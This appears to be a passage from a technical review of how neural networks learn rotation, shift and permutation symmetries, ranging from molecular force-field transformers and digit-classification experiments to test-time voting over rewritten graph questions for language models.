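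Most outputs improved only modestly, so ordinary training on rotated copies had already produced a nearly optimal filter. The exception was the scalar part of the stress, whose equivariance error halved while accuracy fell by less than 1%. The model had started learning stress late and had not finished.

Abbott and colleagues obtained a similar result with a larger PET model trained on nuclear magnetic shielding, a property of individual atoms that affects their NMR signals. Retraining the readout cut the equivariance error by only 2 to 11%, so most of the remaining asymmetry must come from the hidden features. Giving each irrep its own final hidden layer cut the error by 13 to 25% in the larger models. Averaging several separately trained networks reduced the error by the square root of their number, so four networks halve it.

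### The pseudoscalar experiment

Pseudoscalars were almost absent from every layer of PET. To test whether this limits what the model can learn, Domina and colleagues trained it on a purely pseudoscalar target.

The simplest pseudoscalar is the triple product a·(b × c) of three vectors. It is 1 for unit vectors along the x, y and z axes, and −1 for their mirror image. Any pseudoscalar built from only two vectors is zero, because reflection in a plane containing both vectors leaves them unchanged but must flip the pseudoscalar's sign.

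The target was a sum of triple products over the atoms of bromochlorofluoromethane, a molecule with four different atoms attached to a carbon. The dataset had 1,000 copies of the molecule that differed only in orientation and small random displacements of the atoms. For about 120 passes through the data, the error barely changed. Then pseudo components appeared in every layer that could form them, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell steeply.

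Domina and colleagues compare this delay to grokking, but the model also did badly on its training examples during that time, so it had not memorised them.

They attribute this to the useful signal starting out very small. The embeddings describe one edge at a time, so attention has to build the triple product. In a simplified calculation where the non-scalar part of the attention scores has size ε relative to the scalar part, pseudovectors first appear at size ε² and pseudoscalars at ε³. If ε were 0.1, the pseudoscalar part would be about a thousandth of the scalar part and would receive correspondingly weak corrections until it grew.

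The timing alone does not prove this. A correct output is itself a pseudoscalar, so the output had to gain that component when the error fell. A second experiment is more persuasive because it changed the network. The target was the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density. Standard PET made no progress in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting zeros, which lowered its equivariance error. Domina and colleagues then replaced the description of each edge with one that included higher angular orders:

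| Highest order in the input description | Result on the order-8 target |
|---|---|
| 1 (roughly equivalent to standard PET) | Failed |
| 2 | Failed |
| 4 | Learned |
| 8 | Learned |

Order 4 may be enough because one multiplication can double it, just as the square of cos 4θ contains cos 8θ.

### Particle tracks

Domina and colleagues repeated the analysis on PoLAr-MAE, a model from particle physics. It receives the points at which particles left energy in a tank of liquid argon and assigns each point to one of four classes, such as a track or an electron shower. A point's class should not depend on the event's orientation, and the model learned this from randomly rotated examples.

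It usually succeeded. The points whose class changed under rotation were mostly in fine structures that the model classified unreliably anyway. In PET, large equivariance errors also tended to occur alongside large prediction errors.

The hidden layers also looked similar. Scalars dominated, and pseudoscalars were tiny. Successive transformer blocks damped the higher orders, but the convolutional layers after them restored some non-scalar activity. PoLAr-MAE lacks the rich higher orders found in PET's edge features, perhaps because it has no explicit edges.

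### How attention can ignore rotation

Character projections do not show which computation makes a network's answer invariant. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible mechanism in small transformers trained to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points.

The attention score between points x and y is x·B·y, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of x and y, which does not change when both points rotate together. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and so do (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the same vectors after a quarter turn. In practice, the condition on B can be looser, because attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores.

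In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns for new shapes stayed almost the same as the shapes rotated. This gives the network nearly invariant numbers from an early layer.

The same mechanism can produce outputs that rotate with the input, because if the attention weights are invariant and the vectors they average rotate, the average rotates too. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in networks that predict which way a surface faces. They did not intervene on the attention patterns to confirm that the networks rely on them, and they did not study molecules.

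### Does building the symmetry in still help?

The strongest recent evidence in favour comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules and found that the error falls as a power of the computation used, C^(−γ). A larger γ means that extra computation helps more:

| Network | How it handles rotation | γ | Error reduction from ten times the computation |
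|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | Learned | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, with vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, with higher orders | 0.403 | 60% |

If these trends continue, the gap will widen as models grow. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reused a small dataset 100 times, rotated copies prevented overfitting but did not close the gap, and γ stayed at about 0.14. A penalty for asymmetric predictions did not change γ either.

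However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also increased γ, although both versions are exactly equivariant. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, draws a similar lesson from the equivariant model NequIP. NequIP matched or beat an earlier model on water and ice with 133 training examples instead of 133,500. In a controlled comparison, a version limited to scalar features improved more slowly as training data was added, even though it was already rotation-invariant. The advantage came from carrying vectors and higher-order features through the hidden layers, which fits Bloem-Reddy and Teh's remark that invariance is often too strong a constraint in those layers.

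Outside chemistry, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and unconstrained transformers at predicting the motion of interacting rigid bodies. The unconstrained models needed more examples unless they were trained with data augmentation for enough passes through the data. Even then, they performed worse than the equivariant models when given equal computation.

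Bigi and colleagues reach a different conclusion with PET. Their 730-million-parameter model scored 0.924 on a benchmark for finding stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN, and predicted heat-related vibrations better. On a set of drug-like and biological molecules, a smaller PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. The smaller PET model was trained for three times as many passes through the data, though Bigi and colleagues estimate that total computation was about the same.

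The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network as their unconstrained example because training plain transformers was unstable in their tests. Most of their runs also made only one pass through the data. PET has a stronger architecture and had longer to learn the symmetry.

Built-in symmetry can also fail when designers cut the angular order to save computation. Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms, using targets of order up to 6. When the equivariant model MACE kept only lower orders, it often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. PET models of similar size learned every order, though the smallest PET model needed a separate final layer for each irrep. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a compromise, an unconstrained transformer with an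 extra training objective that makes its hidden embeddings change predictably under rotation.

### When a small asymmetry matters

Titanium has a cubic crystal form that is unstable at low temperature. In a perfectly symmetric crystal of this form, the forces cancel exactly, so the crystal stays cubic in a simulation with an equivariant model. Bigi and colleagues found that PET's slight asymmetries pushed the crystal into a different, more stable arrangement. This change is physically plausible, but it can cause errors in software that relies on the crystal's symmetry. Averaging over rotations only delayed the change, but removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

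In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) argue that ordinary test errors miss such problems, and they check symmetries directly. They add that many equivariant architectures build in rotations but not reflections, so even these models may have to learn reflection symmetry from data.

Electron densities are the hardest case for PET so far. Abbott and colleagues found that, for the order-3 and order-4 parts of the density, the equivariance error was at least half as large as the error remaining after averaging over orientations. Larger models reduced both errors by similar factors, so the ratio hardly improved.

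For most other properties, asymmetry was more a sign of bad predictions than a cause of them. When PET predicted a molecule's infrared or Raman spectrum badly, the prediction usually also depended strongly on the molecule's orientation. Averaging the poor predictions over 24 orientations noticeably improved only one molecule's spectrum. The poor predictions were mainly for kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data.

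## Whether learned invariance extends to inputs outside the training data

Training on rotated copies can make a network nearly invariant to rotation on data like its training set. To find out whether the invariance extends to other data, researchers test the network on data they left out of training. The conclusions they can draw from a good result depend on which data they left out.

### What each kind of missing data rules out

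Suppose a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in eight orientations. It might store the training images, learn a separate detector for each digit in each orientation, or learn something about rotation that applies to every digit. All these strategies can reach perfect accuracy on the training set, but they fail on different tests:

| What researchers leave out | Example | Strategy that fails | Strategy that can still pass |
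|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | A tenth of all the rotated images | Storing the training images | A separate detector for each digit in each orientation |
| Part of an orbit | (1, 3), when (3, 1) is in the training set | A table of ordered pairs | A table that sorts each pair first |
| A transformation for a whole class | Every upright 5 | A separate detector for each digit in each orientation | Invariance that works only for digits |
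| The original kind of data | Clothes instead of digits | Invariance that works only for digits | Low sensitivity to every change |

Random splits are a weak test of augmented data, because the training set usually contains each withheld image at other angles.

If the earlier lookup table for pairs of digits puts the smaller number first before looking up the answer, it needs 55 entries instead of 100. A table that sorts this way and is trained on (3, 1) but not (1, 3) gets both right, but it fails on a pair if both orders are missing from the training data. Kvinge and colleagues withheld even more by removing every sum containing a chosen number.

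### Digits with one orientation missing

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to eight evenly spaced angles. They then removed all the upright examples of one digit, such as 5, from the networks' training set. The set still contained 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight.

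A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on randomly withheld images as on the training set, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Accuracy showed no delayed jump like the one seen in modular addition, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Using more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing orientation correctly.

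The training set also contains a misleading pattern, since no upright image in it is a 5. A rotation-invariant network could not learn this pattern, but other networks could, so the test is harder than one that only leaves a gap in the training data.

### A formula for the error

Perin and Deny used the theory of very wide networks to explain these failures. With a standard scaling of the weights, a network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed similarity measure as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The architecture determines this measure, called the neural tangent kernel.

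Suppose we rotate one image of digit A and one image of digit B to N angles each, label the A images +1 and the B images −1, and arrange all 2N images alternately in a ring (A, B, A, B and so on). If the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are in the ring, the matrix K of similarities is circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Its eigenvectors are waves around the ring, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the kernel responds to one frequency.

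If the kernel method fits every image except one, its error on the missing image is

error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

where λ_N belongs to the fastest wave, which alternates between +1 and −1. The formula follows in three steps:

1. For any kernel method that fits its training data exactly, the error on a missing point i is (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii, where y is the list of labels.
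2. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so y is itself the fastest wave. Multiplying it by K⁻¹ just divides it by λ_N, so the numerator has size 1/λ_N.
3. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal because K is circulant, so each is the average of 1/λ.

An error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero.

With only two angles per digit, the formula is easy to work out by hand. Let each image have similarity 1 with itself, a with the other image of the same digit, and b with both images of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and λ_N = 1 + a − 2b. If the missing image has label +1, the predictions are:

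| Case | a | b | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, sparse orbits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| More distinct classes | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Denser orbits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Kernel exactly invariant | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is wrong when another digit looks more similar to the missing image than its rotated copy does. It becomes right if the classes are distinct enough or if neighbouring images in an orbit are similar enough, the two conditions for success that Perin and Deny identify. Both concern how close the images are to one another, and neither requires the network to recognise that a rotation connects them. This matters because rotated copies can be far apart. They point out that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

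Real digits do not alternate this neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K to make it circulant. They had no prior justification for this step, but the resulting formula closely matched the exact kernel predictions for fully connected networks and roughly matched the results from trained networks of ordinary width. When they extended the formula to all ten digits, the predicted accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, much as a trained network's accuracy did.

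### Is there really no mechanism?

Perin and Deny conclude from this match that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries not built into them. If a network could detect the symmetry, its accuracy should at some point exceed what the similarities between images predict, but it never did. They attribute the failure to the kernel, which the architecture fixes in advance and which can't adapt to the symmetries of the data.

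Convolution alone does not guarantee that a network generalizes to unseen shifts. On digits shifted sideways, a convolutional network with a fully connected final layer failed on the missing shift. A network that instead averaged each channel over all positions got it exactly right, because its kernel assigns all shifted copies the same similarity, as in the last row of the table. The averaging network also had low errors on rotated digits, although it has no built-in rotation symmetry. Perin and Deny have no full explanation for this, but they suspect that rotated images share local features.

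The broad conclusion drawn from fixed-kernel theory is too strong. Neural networks can learn modular addition from part of the addition table, and so can kernels that adjust their similarity measure, even though neither has built-in knowledge of the shifts that connect pairs with the same sum. Both adapt to the data during training, whereas the theory assumes a fixed kernel.

Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks may learn symmetries when their features change, and that other datasets or architectures might give different results. Their evidence supports only the claim that networks given standard training did not learn rotational symmetry from an incomplete set of rotated MNIST digits.

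The study shows the risk of augmenting only some classes, since complete augmentation would have supplied the missing upright 5s. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites it more broadly, as a difficulty for data augmentation.

### The dispute over genuine invariance

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained networks on every class in every orientation. They compared three versions of a small fully connected ReLU network on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, leaving out the 9s, which look like upside-down 6s. The first version was exactly invariant because of shared weights and pooling in its first layer. The second learned from augmentation alone. The third added a penalty for giving different class scores to an image and its rotated copy.

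| Network | Accuracy | Change in scores under rotation | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The change in scores is half the squared distance between the two lists of class scores. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the network's answer. Saliency similarity is the cosine similarity between the maps for an image and its rotated copy, after the second map is rotated back.

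The augmented network was nearly as accurate as the exactly invariant one, but its answers depended on different parts of a digit when the digit was rotated. In its last hidden layer, rotated copies of the same digit were often far apart, though still among other examples of the same class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate features for each orientation rather than genuine invariance.

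A network with exactly paired filters has separate features for different orientations, but its saliency maps still turn with the image and have a similarity of 1. Separate features alone therefore don't explain the augmented network's score of 0.17, which suggests that its features for different orientations were not rotated copies of one another. However, the maps keep only pixels whose importance is at least 90% of the maximum, so a small change in the ranking of pixels can make two maps look unrelated. The researchers strengthened the penalty until the similarity reached 0.95, so the penalised network's score is not an independent finding.

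Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with images of clothes from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. The augmented network's invariance declined quickly, even when the clothes were faint, while the other two networks stayed nearly invariant. The exactly invariant network also kept more of its accuracy than the augmented one, but the penalised network had this advantage only in a parallel experiment with sideways shifts.

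### New objects, random patterns and photographs

A more favourable result comes from Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*. They pasted photographs of objects, such as animals and household items, onto nature scenes. They trained a separate 18-layer convolutional network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blurring and changes of colour. Their measure of sensitivity is a ratio:

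sensitivity = (average distance between the activations for two transformed versions of an image) / (average distance between the activations for two random images)

A value of 0 means that the last hidden layer is invariant. A value of 1 means that transforming an image changes the activations as much as replacing it with a random one. These are the average sensitivities:

| How the network was trained | Same objects | New objects | Random patterns | CIFAR-10 photographs |
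|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tested transformation | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| With another transformation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| With no transformation | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects. The score for the training objects could be partly due to their labels, since training pushes all versions of an object towards the same answer. Labels can't explain the score for new objects, which had none in training. A separate detector for each training object can't easily explain it either.

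A network trained on transformed objects was less sensitive to the transformations than one trained on untransformed objects, by 0.25 on the original objects but only 0.07 on the less familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. Speicher and colleagues describe the invariance that remains when the images change as medium to high, which fits the results for new objects much better than those for the photographs.

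Networks trained on random patterns learned an invariance that extended only partly to new random patterns. Their sensitivity was 0.12 on the training patterns and 0.44 on new ones, compared with 0.69 for networks trained without transformations. How well invariance extends to new inputs therefore depends on the kind of training data as well as its distance from the test data.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, learned invariance weakened as the images became less familiar. Moskalev and colleagues measured unscaled changes in the output of a small network trained on 10,000 digits against plain backgrounds. Speicher and colleagues measured relative changes in a hidden layer of a larger network trained on 50,000 images with varied backgrounds. A digit blended with a shirt is also unlike anything in the training set, while a new object on a nature scene is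 a much smaller change.

The success with new objects doesn't necessarily contradict Perin and Deny's result either, because the task was easier. The activations only had to stay similar, whereas Perin and Deny's networks had to choose the correct label. The transformations were also drawn at random instead of being limited to eight fixed angles, which may have made the orbits denser.

Learned invariance can also carry over to tasks where it is harmful. In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to classify the original images. They then froze its hidden layers and trained a new output layer to identify the ten pasted objects. The network was right only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for a network whose training images had no pasted objects. Training had made the hidden layers insensitive to the objects because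 the objects were irrelevant to the original task.

### Where augmentation gives exact invariance

In a linear network, which has no activation functions, learned invariance also holds for inputs outside the training data. Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* that training on every transformed copy of the data leads to the same best solution as building invariance into the network. The theorem assumes squared error and transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations.

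For example, suppose a network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and trains on (3, 1) and (1, 3), both with the answer 4. The only weights that fit both examples are w1 = w2 = 1, so the network is symmetric for every input, not just these two. The theorem is harder to prove for networks with a narrow hidden layer, because the layer limits which linear functions the network can compute, and the average of two such functions may not be one of them. Adding a penalty for asymmetry instead of augmenting the data gives the same solution only as the penalty becomes infinitely strong.

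Duan and Montúfar checked the result on 1,000 MNIST images in four orientations, using a linear network with five hidden units. The network's overall weights became nearly equal on pixels that swap places under rotation. But a linear function unaffected by these rotations can use only the total brightness of each set of four such pixels, so it discards a lot of information about shape.

The theorem is consistent with the results of Moskalev and colleagues, who used ReLU networks and a different loss function. A ReLU network can apply different linear functions to different inputs, so it can behave symmetrically near the training data and asymmetrically elsewhere. In Duan and Montúfar's experiments with nonlinear networks, invariance was harder to learn from data when the models were more expressive.

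Symmetric data also constrains training less than one might expect. As Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) point out in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, a network that starts equivariant stays equivariant when it trains on fully augmented data. But for a typical random start and a loss such as the logistic loss, they prove that a finite data symmetry creates no new conserved quantities, which are functions of the weights that stay constant throughout training. With squared error, the symmetry can create them in some networks, including linear ones.

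### Spectral decay

A network can become invariant to rotation by becoming less sensitive to every change in its input. Moskalev and colleagues call this spectral decay. It could explain both why their penalised network was so stable on unfamiliar images and why its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9%.

Their proof covers a linear network, whose output is W·x. The penalty for a transformation G depends on the difference ε = x − G·x, and minimising it in very small steps gives

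W(t) = W(0)·exp(−εεᵀt)

As training time t grows, the network loses sensitivity to changes in the direction of ε. The largest singular value of W, which is the most the network can amplify any change in its input, cannot increase.

However, this result does not imply that sensitivity to other changes falls. Take the function 3·x1 + x2, which gives 10 for (3, 1) and 6 for (1, 3). The penalty changes both weights to 2, so the output becomes 8 for both orders. Adding 1 to both inputs still raises the output by 4.

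The argument for a general loss of sensitivity therefore depends on the experiments. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For both rotations and shifts, this value was considerably smaller in the penalised networks than in those trained with augmentation alone. Three versions of the penalty, including one that divided by the size of the scores, reduced both this value and accuracy.

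Other networks became more symmetric without such a large loss. Bökman and Kahl's invariance penalty, for example, reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. Augmentation without a penalty can also preserve information about how an image has moved. *SEIS* measured a network in which an encoder compressed each image and a decoder restored its spatial detail. Augmentation raised equivariance in an early decoder layer from about 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance remained fairly low throughout the decoder.

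### Memorising one label per orbit

Even exact invariance is compatible with memorisation. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, construct networks that are exactly invariant to shifts but can fit any assignment of two labels to a set of images, as long as shifted copies of an image have the same label. The shifts are circular, so pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge. Their method works as follows:

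1. Apply random filters at every position in the image. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a random training image with the label +1. Add a second-layer filter that responds to this image, and to images similar to it after some shift, but to no image with the label −1.
3. Set aside all the positive images that the new filter detects, and repeat step 2 until none are left.
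4. Take the maximum response of each second-layer filter over all positions. Output +1 if any filter responds, and −1 otherwise.

Taking the maximum makes the output exactly invariant to shifts, but the network is still a kind of lookup table, with one entry for each cluster of similar images rather than for each image. Random labels need more entries than labels that follow a simple pattern because fewer neighbouring images share a label.

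The number of filters in the second layer measures how much this table can compress real data. On MNIST, the method fit about 90% of the images with relatively few filters, then needed roughly one more filter for each additional image. On CIFAR-10, it reached that point after fitting only about 40% of the images.

Built-in invariance reduces the number of units a network needs to store its training images. Dirksen and colleagues made datasets that contained every image in four shifted positions. A similar construction without built-in invariance needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the invariant one on MNIST and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR-10. Both ratios are close to four, the number of positions it had to store separately for each image.

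These networks would pass any test that withheld only shifted copies of the training images. Passing would be evidence that a network is invariant to shifts, but not that it has learned a rule for the answers. To test for a rule, researchers have to withhold entire orbits, meaning images along with all their shifted copies.

Augmentation can still reduce memorisation of individual examples. An earlier theorem limits the average gap between a network's test and training losses to

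√(2R²·I/m)

where m is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the examples. R measures how much the loss can vary, and is at most ½ if the loss is always between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples and 200 units of information, the gap is at most 0.1. With 50 units, it is at most 0.05.

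*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) extends this theorem to augmented data. Its bound adds terms for the mismatch between the original and augmented data and for the network's sensitivity to the choice of transformations. All the terms depend on the greatest distance a transformation can move an input. Larger transformations reduce the information the weights can retain about individual examples but allow a larger mismatch, so moderate ones should work best. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, small rotations and shifts reduced the information the weights retained.

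### Language models and rewritten questions

Language models face many symmetries that their training covers only in part. For instance, renumbering the nodes of a graph (a network of nodes and connections) doesn't change how many connections it has. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) asked four small open-weight language models questions about graphs, and rewrote each question by renumbering the nodes and reordering the list of connections.

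They compared a single answer with a vote over 16 answers to the original question and a vote over answers to 16 rewritten versions. The graphs had 24 nodes for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for the other models. The last column gives the share of questions for which the model's single most likely answer was not the same across all 16 versions:

| Model | Question | One answer | 16 answers, original version | 16 answers, rewritten versions | Answer changed |
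|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Number of connections | 42% | 81% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Number of connections | 28% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | Number of connections | 71% | 89% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Number of connections | 63% | 71% | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Whether a connection exists | 98% | 99% | 100% | 17% |

The models are not invariant to these rewritings. But how often their answers change also depends on their accuracy, as it does for a + b and b + a. A model that is right 98% of the time and makes unrelated errors across 16 versions of each question would change its answer on about 28% of questions. Qwen2.5-14B had that accuracy but changed its answer on 17%.

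Asking the original question repeatedly cannot reveal how the model responds to other versions. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this by constructing two models that behave identically on the original question but favour different answers when averaged over all its versions. A method that uses only the original question cannot distinguish the two models, so if they are equally likely, it picks the wrong answer at least half the time.

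Averaging over every version is impractical, because a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible numberings. The theorem guarantees that a random sample approximates the full average well if the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, and for 20 nodes that logarithm is about 42. In measurements on language models, the sample did not need to grow with the size of the graph. With n versions, the error was close to 1/√n of the original variation, so 16 versions left about a quarter of it.

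Some symmetries change the answer in a predictable way, and this change has to be reversed before votes are counted. When Tahmasebi and Weber reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, they converted each chosen letter back to the original order before counting votes. Voting this way raised accuracy from 91.8% to 94.6%. Without the conversion, accuracy fell to 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

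Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one across the different versions, but it can't correct an error that the model makes in most of them. The models tended to report a closed loop in small graphs that had none, and voting lowered their accuracy on these graphs. Rewriting was significantly better than repeating the original question in 24 of the 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, and significantly worse in 3.

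Like other averaging at test time, the vote does not change the hidden layers. Training can instead make the model itself invariant. Tahmasebi and Weber showed this with a transformer of 0.8 million parameters, trained to count connections in graphs. When they wrote every training graph in one standard format, the model was perfect on that format but only 85% accurate on random rewritings. Voting over 16 rewritings raised its accuracy to 99.5%. When they trained the same model on random rewritings, it became invariant, and voting did not improve its accuracy further.
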